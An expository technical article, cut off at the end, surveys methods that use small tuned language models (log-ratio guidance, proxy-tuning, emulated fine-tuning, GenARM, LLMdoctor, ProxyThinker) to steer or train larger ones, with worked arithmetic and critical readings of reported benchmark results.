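# Using small aligned models to steer and train larger language models

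## What a small tuned model can offer a larger one

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In tuning, or post-training, developers adjust it with much less data so that it follows instructions, gives answers that people like or solves problems more reliably. Tuning a large model is expensive and has to be repeated for each new model. To try to avoid this repetition, a family of methods, most of them published since 2023, tunes a small model, which costs less, and uses the result to guide or train a larger one.

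The expense of tuning is clearest in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that every update needs fresh answers from the model in training, so a larger model slows down every step. It cites the Polaris project, which ran RL for at least a week on 32 data-centre GPUs to train a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Untuned large models, by contrast, are easy to get. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical case of a group that can download both Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B but can afford to tune only Falcon-7B.

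A small tuned model can offer a larger one the change that tuning made. The large model doesn't need the small model's answers, which may well be worse than its own. To isolate the change, the methods compare the small model after tuning ($\pi_+$) with the same model before tuning ($\pi_-$). The large model before any help is $\pi_L$.

### How tuning changes a model's probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, and tuning shifts these probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the sum of their log probabilities.

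The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example responses of high quality. Preference tuning usually comes next. People, or another model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to these choices, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then use RL to raise the expected score:

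$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_-(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_-(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate near the text it was fitted on, and because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* that tuning barely changes the model if $\beta$ is too high. If it is too low, the model drifts into text that scores well for the wrong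 reasons.

### The log-ratio as a reward

This objective has an exact solution, and the solution is what makes a pair of small models useful. Write the KL term out as an average, divide everything by $-\beta$, and the problem becomes one of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of $\pi_-$'s probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that they sum to one:

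$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_-(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over all possible responses. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The factor $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same. So the optimum is $\pi^*$ itself. If tuning reached it, then $\pi_+=\pi^*$, and taking logarithms gives

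$$\log\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)-\log Z(x).$$

The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much tuning raised or lowered the probability of a response. The right side is the reward, up to a scale $1/\beta$ and a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Anyone who has both checkpoints can therefore compute the reward, up to that scale and constant, without seeing the reward model or the preference data. The log-ratio used this way is called the implicit reward.

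The per-prompt constant is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by such a constant imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimum. The scale is a bigger problem. Feng and colleagues observe that $\beta$ cannot be determined from the two checkpoints, so a user has to find a suitable strength by trial or by an automatic rule.

The identity assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training runs stop short of it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up to Feng and colleagues' work, states the identity only for an idealised run. Mitchell and colleagues get round this by noting that any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio. That is correct, but it does not guarantee that the log-ratio is the reward people had in mind. If the tuning taught the small model a bad habit, the log-ratio will score that habit highly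 too.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the identity in order to drop the reward model from preference tuning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the standard Bradley–Terry assumption that a person picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward makes the awkward $Z(x)$ cancel, and leaves a loss that one can compute directly from pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

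$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_-(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_-(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, which becomes $\pi_+$. Many of the small pairs in this literature are a DPO model and the SFT model it started from. In those pairs, "untuned" means only that $\pi_-$ has not been tuned on preferences, and it can already follow instructions.

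### Putting the large model in the small one's place

Nothing in the derivation requires the reward and the starting model to come from the same place. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, make this separation explicit: one reference model defines the reward, and a different one limits how far the result may move. So take the small pair's reward, $\beta\log(\pi_+/\pi_-)$, and solve the same KL-penalised problem with $\pi_L$ as the starting point and a penalty $\lambda$. The optimum is

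$$\pi_{\mathrm{tilt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_L(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}.$$

This is the tilted distribution, where the exponent $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w=0$ the large model is unchanged. At $w=1$ it is penalized as strongly for moving away from its starting distribution as the small model was during tuning, and above 1 it moves further.

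Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small untuned model misreads the question and often gives his birth year. The small tuned model answers with a city but does not know which. The large untuned model knows the city but also tends to give the year. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | Right city | Wrong city | Birth year |
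|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned ($\pi_-$) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Small, tuned ($\pi_+$) | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ratio $\pi_+/\pi_-$ | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Large, before help ($\pi_L$) | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Tilted, $w=1$ | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Tilted, $w=2$ | 87% | 12% | 1% |

The small pair shifts the large model towards answering with a place, but not towards any particular place, so the large model's seven-to-one odds between the cities stay the same at any $w$. If tuning had also pushed the small model towards the wrong city, the tilt would have passed that error on to the large model.

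Computing the tilted distribution exactly for whole responses is infeasible, because the rescaling factor is a sum over every possible text. The log-ratio splits into one term per token, which suggests tilting and rescaling each next-token distribution separately. This takes little compute but is an approximation, because rescaling at every step does not give the same result as rescaling once over complete responses. The methods in this family differ mainly in how they approximate the tilted distribution. Some, such as emulated fine-tuning, change the large model's token probabilities as it generates. Others, such as chunk-level beam search, have the large model write several continuations and use the small pair's log-ratio to choose which to keep. A third group trains the large model, so that the small pair can be discarded afterwards. A related technique, weight extrapolation, needs no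 small model and pushes a model's own weights further in the direction that tuning moved them.

### The 2023 experiment with weak labels

The phrase "weak-to-strong" comes from a different arrangement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, were concerned with a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

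$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model trained on weak labels scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. Later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same three steps and ratio.

The large models outperformed their small supervisors on almost all of the 22 language classification tasks. They recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisors were very weak, and the largest models often recovered more than half. They did much worse at reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred. On this task they usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the task closest to alignment, so the language classification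 results are a poor guide to how well a large model would learn preferences from a small one.

Burns and colleagues explain the good results by saying that the weak supervisor only has to bring out what the strong model already knows. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Adding a loss term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap in size. And for the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples came close to full fine-tuning on many tasks, so the ability was easy to elicit.

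However, a student that fits its weak supervisor's labels perfectly also copies the supervisor's mistakes, and so does no better than the supervisor. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) provides theoretical support for this concern. It gives bounds that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the weak model is, and warns against training too long on that model's labels.

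The small pair supplies the difference between two models, whereas Burns and colleagues' small model supplied labels. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* that subtracting one small model from the other cancels what they have in common, including most of their shared limits, and keeps the direction in which the better one improved. Without this subtraction, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to imitate a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3% after RL, and the larger model's score fell to roughly 50%. Subtraction only removes faults that were there before tuning, so any faults the tuning introduced remain in the difference.

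### Elicitation, upward transfer and the strict case

When a small pair improves a large model, the improvement may be elicitation or upward transfer. In elicitation, the large model already had the behaviour or ability but seldom showed it, and the small pair makes it appear more often. In upward transfer, the large model gains a new preference or ability from the small model's tuning. The Yo-Yo Ma example is elicitation, since the large model already gave the right city a third of the time. If a large model took up an arbitrary house style from a small model tuned to follow it, that would be upward transfer of a preference, even though the large model could always have written that way on request.

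The formula for the tilted distribution does not show which account is right. It only reweights responses that $\pi_L$ could already produce, which suggests elicitation, but the weights multiply across tokens. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 100 tokens multiplies the weight of the whole response by about 80 million, so a response that the large model would in practice never have written can become common.

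A case is strictly weak-to-strong if the tuned small model scores below the large model on the task before any guidance. A gain in such a case rules out plain imitation, but it could still come from either elicitation or upward transfer. In other cases, the large model may just have caught up with a better small one. Yu and colleagues' main experiment falls outside the strict case. Their 4-billion-parameter model averages 48.8% on four mathematics benchmarks after RL, while the 8-billion-parameter model it helps to train starts at 17.0%. Feng and colleagues report both kinds of case in one table. Their tuned small model scores 51.3% on AIME 2024, which is below the starting scores of two of the models they train (56.7% and 72.5%) and above that of the third (48.3%).

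### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its length-controlled win rate

General helpfulness has no answer key, and much of this literature measures it with one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the benchmark's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

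Judge models favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is and how much the two answers differ in length. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. After this correction, the same prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

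In the strict case, the small model can score far below the large one on this scale. The tuned 7-billion-parameter models that Zhou and colleagues use as guides win around 10% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the models they steer, wins 34.4% before steering. The correction for length is only partial. Claude 2.1 still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for more detail instead of brevity. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, but a fair part of a three- or four-point gain on AlpacaEval could come from style.

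## Adding the small models' signal to the large model's token probabilities

The most direct use of a pair of small models is to change the large model's next-token probabilities while it generates a response. This doesn't require retraining the large model, and a user can change the strength of the guidance from one response to the next.

### One decoding step

Suppose the large model has already written part of a response. The next token then comes from five operations:

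1. Each of the three models ($\pi_L$, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$) processes the prompt and the response so far. This takes one forward pass, or run through the network, per model.
2. Each model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Call these $z_L$, $z_+$ and $z_-$.
3. The decoding program computes $z_L + w(z_+ - z_-)$ for every token.
4. The softmax function exponentiates these sums and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities.
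5. The program draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the response, which all three models process at the next step.

A logit equals the log probability plus a constant that all tokens at that step share, and the softmax cancels the constants. Adding logits therefore has the same effect as multiplying probabilities:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_L(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{w}$$

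Here $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the tilted distribution, computed for one token at a time. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ($\pi_L$) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small, untuned ($\pi_-$) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small, tuned ($\pi_+$) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ratio $\pi_+/\pi_-$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
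| Large × ratio | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Result at $w=1$ | 0.208 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Result at $w=2$ | 0.057 | 0.852 | 0.091 |

The products add up to 1.2, so dividing each by 1.2 gives the probabilities at $w=1$. Token 3 loses probability even though tuning didn't change the small model's probability for it, because token 2 now takes a larger share of the total. At $w=2$ the program squares the ratios before multiplying.

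As $w$ grows further, all the probability moves to the token with the largest ratio, which may not be the tuned small model's top choice. If tuning raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10, and at a high enough $w$ it becomes more likely than a token that tuning raised from 0.3 to 0.6. Ratios between tiny probabilities are also unreliable, so a high $w$ can produce nonsense.

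### Why this differs from the target for whole responses

Rescaling at every step is what makes the method cheap, but it changes the result. Take a case with three possible responses: A followed by c, A followed by something else, and B on its own. The large model opens with A or B at 0.5 each, and follows A with c only 10% of the time. The untuned small model also opens with A at 0.5, but follows it with c at 0.5. Tuning raises these two figures to 0.667 and 0.75. At $w=1$ the whole-response probabilities are:

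| Response | Large | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Sequence-level target | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then c | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.136 | 0.167 |
| A, then something else | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.409 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.333 |

Token-by-token addition gives A a probability of 0.667 as the first token, while the sequence-level target gives it 0.545. As the ratio column shows, tuning made only one response more likely, A followed by c, and cut the probability of the other two by a third. Tuning made the small model open with A more often because c follows A at least half the time in both small models, tuned and untuned. In the large model, c seldom follows A, so opening with A leads to the favoured response less often. Token-by-token addition doesn't account for this difference, and it even raises the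 probability of A followed by something else, which tuning had lowered.

The exact probability of a first token $a$ contains a factor for everything that may come after it:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{tilt}}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_L(a\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a\mid x)}{\pi_-(a\mid x)}\right)^{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_L(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_+(y'\mid x,a)}{\pi_-(y'\mid x,a)}\right)^{w}\right]$$

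Here $y'$ is the rest of the response. Token-by-token addition leaves out the last factor, the average ratio over the large model's continuations. At $w=1$, this average would be 1 if the continuations came from the untuned small model instead, because weighting $\pi_+/\pi_-$ by $\pi_-$ leaves $\pi_+$, whose probabilities sum to 1. Token-by-token addition is therefore exact at $w=1$ when the large model continues a text as the untuned small model would. In the example, the factor is $0.1\times1.5+0.9\times0.5=0.6$ after A and 1 after B. Including it changes the weights from 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B to 0.4 and 0.333, which gives A a probability of 54.5%.

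The token-by-token version produces the favoured response more often than the target does (16.7% against 13.6%), but its KL divergence from the large model is about twice as high (0.118 against 0.055). The error should be largest where small and large models continue a text differently, for example when an opening leads to a good response only if the model can carry out a long argument.

### Steering GPT-2 and GPT-3 away from toxic text

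In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this way of combining three models to reduce toxic output. They tuned one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on online comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, and another, the "anti-expert", on toxic comments. They then steered GPT-2 Large with the difference between the two at $w=2$. Later work instead compares one small model before and after tuning.

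They gave the model 10,000 harmless prompts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. Without guidance, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 52.0%. Guides based on the smallest GPT-2 cut this to 11.8%, and guides as large as the steered model did no better, at 12.8%. The large guides produced more fluent text than the small ones. Perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability, was 25.5 without guidance, 38.2 with the small guides and 32.4 with the large ones.

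Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the subtraction. When the non-toxic expert wrote the continuations alone, the figure was still 46.4%. The same guides reduced the figure for GPT-3 Ada from 51.5% to 11.1%. Guides tuned on only about 650 comments, which took three minutes on one GPU, matched the best earlier method. People who compared single continuations saw a smaller effect than the classifier figures suggest. They judged the steered text less toxic than plain GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, partly because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless anyway.

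DExperts also guards against unreliable ratios. Before adding the guides' logits, it keeps only the large model's most probable tokens. In the toxicity experiments, these were the smallest set covering 90% of the probability. The guides can then only reweight tokens that were already plausible under the large model, so each step is a case of elicitation, though the whole response may not be.

### Separating the scale of pre-training from the scale of tuning

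Mitchell and colleagues derived the same formula in 2023 from the theory of KL-penalised tuning, with $w$ fixed at 1. They called the method emulated fine-tuning because it imitates the result of tuning a model without tuning it. It also let them experiment with pre-training at one scale and tuning at another, which ordinary training does not allow.

They compared four systems in each of three model families. With Llama-2, the four were:

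| System | Scale of pre-training | Scale of tuning | How it generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model | 7B | 7B | 7B chat model alone |
| Up-scaled | 70B | 7B | 70B base + (7B chat − 7B base) |
| Down-scaled | 7B | 70B | 7B base + (70B chat − 70B base) |
| Large tuned model | 70B | 70B | 70B chat model alone |

The other families were Falcon, at 7 and 180 billion parameters, and Llama-1 with its tuned version Vicuna. Each system answered 256 everyday requests from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dialogues and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 rated factuality by looking for factual errors, and helpfulness by estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied. The researchers rescaled each measure so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

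Averaged over model families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality but improved helpfulness less. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge comes mainly from large-scale pre-training, and that tuning at a larger scale makes answers more helpful.

The 70% figure takes the small tuned model as its zero point, so it measures what the large model's pre-training adds to the small model's tuning. It does not measure the share of the large model's own improvement that the pair of small models can deliver. The Llama-1 comparison is also uneven, since the largest Vicuna had 33 billion parameters and the large base model had 65 billion.

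The factuality scores depend on GPT-4 checking facts accurately. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. The researchers had picked a model that made errors in about half its answers, so guessing would have matched the crowdworkers about half the time. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 was more accurate than the hurried crowdworkers, but the check was small and the researchers knew which result they hoped for.

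Even with these reservations, the experiment supports elicitation for facts. The 7-billion-parameter pair could not have supplied knowledge that the 7-billion-parameter chat model lacked, so the extra accuracy must come from the large model. For helpfulness, however, tuning a small model seems to miss something that tuning a large model would have taught.

### Proxy-tuning and how much of the gap it closes

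*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula, again at $w=1$, to standard benchmarks. Its main experiment steered the untuned Llama-2-70B with the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version. The benchmarks were AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), GSM (arithmetic word problems), ToxiGen (whether a model continues hateful text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), which has open-ended and multiple-choice forms.

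| | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM accuracy | ToxiGen, toxic | TruthfulQA, open-ended | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% | 55.9% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% | 42.3% |
| 70B, steered | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| 70B, tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 68.3% |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closes 88.1% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, averaged over the five tests, but the figure is about 97% on AlpacaFarm and only about 53% on arithmetic. The small tuned model also scores far above the untuned large model on every test, so none of these cases is strictly weak-to-strong. By the same measure, using the 7B chat model alone would close about three-quarters of the gap. Only the further improvement over the small model, such as nine points on arithmetic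 and five and a half on AlpacaFarm, requires both models.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned one, and was only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which steering leaves intact. Another possible explanation is that the small chat model is more cautious, and steering makes the large model more cautious too. Their test of guidance strength gives this some support. As $w$ rose from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often.

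The method did worse on code. The guide, a 7B model further trained on Python, solved 53.6% of the problems in DS-1000, a set of programming questions from Stack Overflow. The steered 70B model solved only 50.6%, so the small model alone would have been the better choice. Regrouping the sum as $z_+ + (z_L - z_-)$ helps explain this result, because it shows that the method starts from the tuned small model and adds whatever the large model learned in pre-training that the untuned small one did not. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pre-training does little to help a model that has already specialised.

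Two further experiments come closer to upward transfer. In the first, Liu and colleagues tuned a 7B model on GSM's worked solutions, which mark the final answer with four hash signs. When steered by this model, the larger models used the marker in more than 99.7% of their answers. The marker is arbitrary and only the small model had been tuned to use it, so it must have come from that tuning. Steering also raised the 70B model's accuracy from 9.6% to 53.9%, well above the small model's own 40.6%. It seems the small model supplied the format and the step-by-step approach, while the large model did more of the reasoning correctly.

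In the other experiment, the researchers used Llama-2-7B to steer GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about news from after GPT-3.5's reported training cutoff. They had further trained the small model on articles about the questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This case is strictly weak-to-strong, and the small model is the most likely source of the new facts, so the result is some evidence that knowledge can transfer from a smaller model to a larger one. However, the gain is small, and the conditions were favorable because the researchers had retrieved ten articles for each test question.

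Comparing the 13B model's probabilities before and after steering shows where the guidance acts. In the equations the model wrote for GSM, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model chooses what to calculate, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most were in phrases like "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". This fits the view that the pair of small models mostly transmits style and ways of approaching a problem.

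### One small reward model in place of the pair

All of these methods run two small models. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with one small model trained to score tokens. An ordinary reward model is of little use during decoding because it learns to grade finished responses. Its scores for partial responses are unreliable, and completing the response for every candidate token takes far too long.

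GenARM defines the reward of a response as the log probability that a small language model $\pi_r$ assigns to it, which splits into one term per token. Training uses the same preference pairs as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)-\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss without the untuned model, and $\beta_r$ is a scaling constant. At each decoding step, the program rescales $\pi_L\,\pi_r^{\,w}$ and samples from the result.

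Xu and colleagues prove that a log probability can represent any reward up to a harmless per-prompt constant, even though probabilities have to sum to one. For a reward $r$, that log probability is $\log\big(e^{r(x,y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}\big)$. However, the proof concerns whole responses. GenARM also rescales at every token, so the mismatch in the example with A and B applies to it as well.

Dropping the untuned model has another drawback. In the formula, GenARM is equivalent to using a $\pi_-$ that gives every token the same probability. Since $\pi_r$ starts as an ordinary small language model, its scores probably still reflect that model's general token probabilities as well as human preferences. Using the untuned model as $\pi_-$ would cancel much of the general part.

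With a 7B reward model and a 7B base model, GenARM performs about as well as DPO. GPT-4 rated its answers better than DPO's in 48.0% of comparisons and worse in 45.1%. ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, won only 24.4% of its comparisons with DPO. GenARM took 7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q, which looks ahead from each candidate token, took 131.

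To test weak-to-strong guidance, Xu and colleagues trained a 7B reward model and used it to guide Tulu 2 SFT models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, using Tulu2-7B, the smallest SFT model, as the baseline instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo. At 70B, GenARM recovered more than 70% of the gap between the SFT model and its DPO version. However, a method's apparent success can depend a good deal on the baseline. Against GPT-4's answers, the recovery fell to a little over 60% on the length-controlled win rate and 50% on the raw one. With that baseline, picking the best of 16 complete answers with a 7B reward model beat both GenARM and the 70B DPO model on the length-controlled measure, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the short answers that best-of-16 produced.

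The choice of baseline also affects the strongest claim in this group. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tulu2-70B guided by a 7B model reaches a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% against Tulu2-7B, while the 70B model after direct DPO reaches 82.0% against the same opponent. A half-point difference on 805 prompts is well within sampling error, and using an opponent a tenth of the size makes it harder to tell two strong systems apart. The result supports rough parity with DPO on this test but doesn't show that the guided model is better.

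LLMdoctor uses the same kind of decoding formula as GenARM, at $w=0.8$, but trains the guide differently. Shen and colleagues argue that a single label for a whole response gives little information about which tokens made it good or bad, so neutral words such as "and" may receive credit. They prompt an SFT model in two ways, once to be a thorough assistant and once to be a lazy one that loses points for being helpful. A token counts as important if its log probability differs strongly between the two prompts. Important tokens get positive rewards in preferred responses and negative rewards in rejected ones, and all other tokens get zero.

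The guide then trains on every stretch of every response. Write $s_m$ for the response after its first $m$ tokens. The main loss pushes the guide towards satisfying

$$\sum_{k=m}^{n-1}\log\pi_r(y_{k+1}\mid s_k)=\log\frac{Q(s_n)V(s_n)}{Q(s_m)V(s_m)},$$

where $Q$ comes from the token rewards so far and $V$ is a learned estimate of how promising the partial response is. The aim is to spread probability over good continuations in proportion to their value, so that the guide doesn't settle on a single favourite. In the 70B experiment the token rewards came from the 7B SFT model, so the large model took no part in training its guide.

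Shen and colleagues also argue that in earlier methods of this kind, a small guide caps the large model's performance. They prove that as the guidance strength $w$ goes to infinity, sampling from $\pi_L\,\pi_r^{\,w}$ turns into choosing the guide's most probable token. The proof is sound, but it only covers the limit, and it applies equally to LLMdoctor, which multiplies the same two distributions. At moderate strength, the combination can beat both models. Suppose the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.5 and 0.1, while the guide gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Each model alone prefers a wrong token, but their normalized product gives the right one 62%. The proof does explain why too much guidance hurts. In a test with 7B models, LLMdoctor performed best at a strength of 0.8 and got worse beyond that.

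A user can also balance conflicting preferences by combining several guides, each with its own weight. Mitchell and colleagues did this with one pair of models for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and Xu and colleagues used two 7B reward models to steer a 65B model. GenARM needs a separate reward model for each preference. *PARM* (2025) keeps GenARM's token-level reward but blends the preferences within one model's parameters, and *UniARM* (2026) extends this approach.

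### Guiding a larger model's reasoning

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small pair to transfer reasoning habits to a large model. The models answer questions about images, and the tuned small model was trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. This training tends to make a model pause, check its work and correct itself. In one example, all three models receive the same faulty solution. The two untuned models go straight to a final answer, while the tuned small model puts high probability on words like "Wait" and "However". On its own, the tuned small model then only repeats the answer options. When the small pair's log-ratio steers the large model, the large model finds and corrects the mistake.

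Their most informative comparison uses CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations. They tuned a 2B model on the same training set in two ways, reaching 61.0% with SFT and 58.4% with RL. Both scores are below the 62.7% of the untuned 7B model they wanted to steer, so both cases are strictly weak-to-strong. Guidance from the SFT version left the 7B model almost unchanged at 62.5%, while guidance from the lower-scoring RL version raised it to 66.3%. How well the small model performs therefore matters less than what tuning changed in it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the large model simply copies its guide.

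The results on mathematics are less consistent. Xiao and colleagues steered 32B and 72B models with three different 7B guides on five benchmarks, at $w=0.5$. Scores rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in 6. They highlight a result on MathVision, a set of 3,040 problems, where OpenVLThinker-7B raised the 32B model's score from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above the 40.5% of a 32B model trained with RL directly. Tuning had raised the guide's own score only from 25.1% to 25.3%, yet it seems to have helped the large model by 2.4 points, which looks like elicitation of an ability the small model lacks. But the same guide lowered the 72B model's score by 1.9 points, and another guide, whose own score had risen by almost 8 points, raised the 32B model's by only 0.4. The gains are so irregular that the single best result deserves little weight. The steered models also gained little on MMMU, which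 tests knowledge across many subjects.

Xiao and colleagues varied $w$ on two of the benchmarks and report that the method gives substantial gains without tuning $w$. The formula suggests a reason for keeping $w$ below 1. At $w=1$, wherever the large model and the untuned small model assign the same probabilities, their terms cancel and the output is exactly the tuned small model's. Raising $w$ towards 1 therefore brings the large model's output closer to that of the weaker small model on those tokens. Beyond 1, the output moves past the tuned small model's and increasingly favours the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning.

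### Vocabulary, access and cost

The sum $z_L + w(z_+ - z_-)$ only makes sense if all three models split text into the same tokens. The models don't have to belong to the same family, but most experiments use models from one family. The GPT-3.5 test avoided this problem because its answers were single letters.

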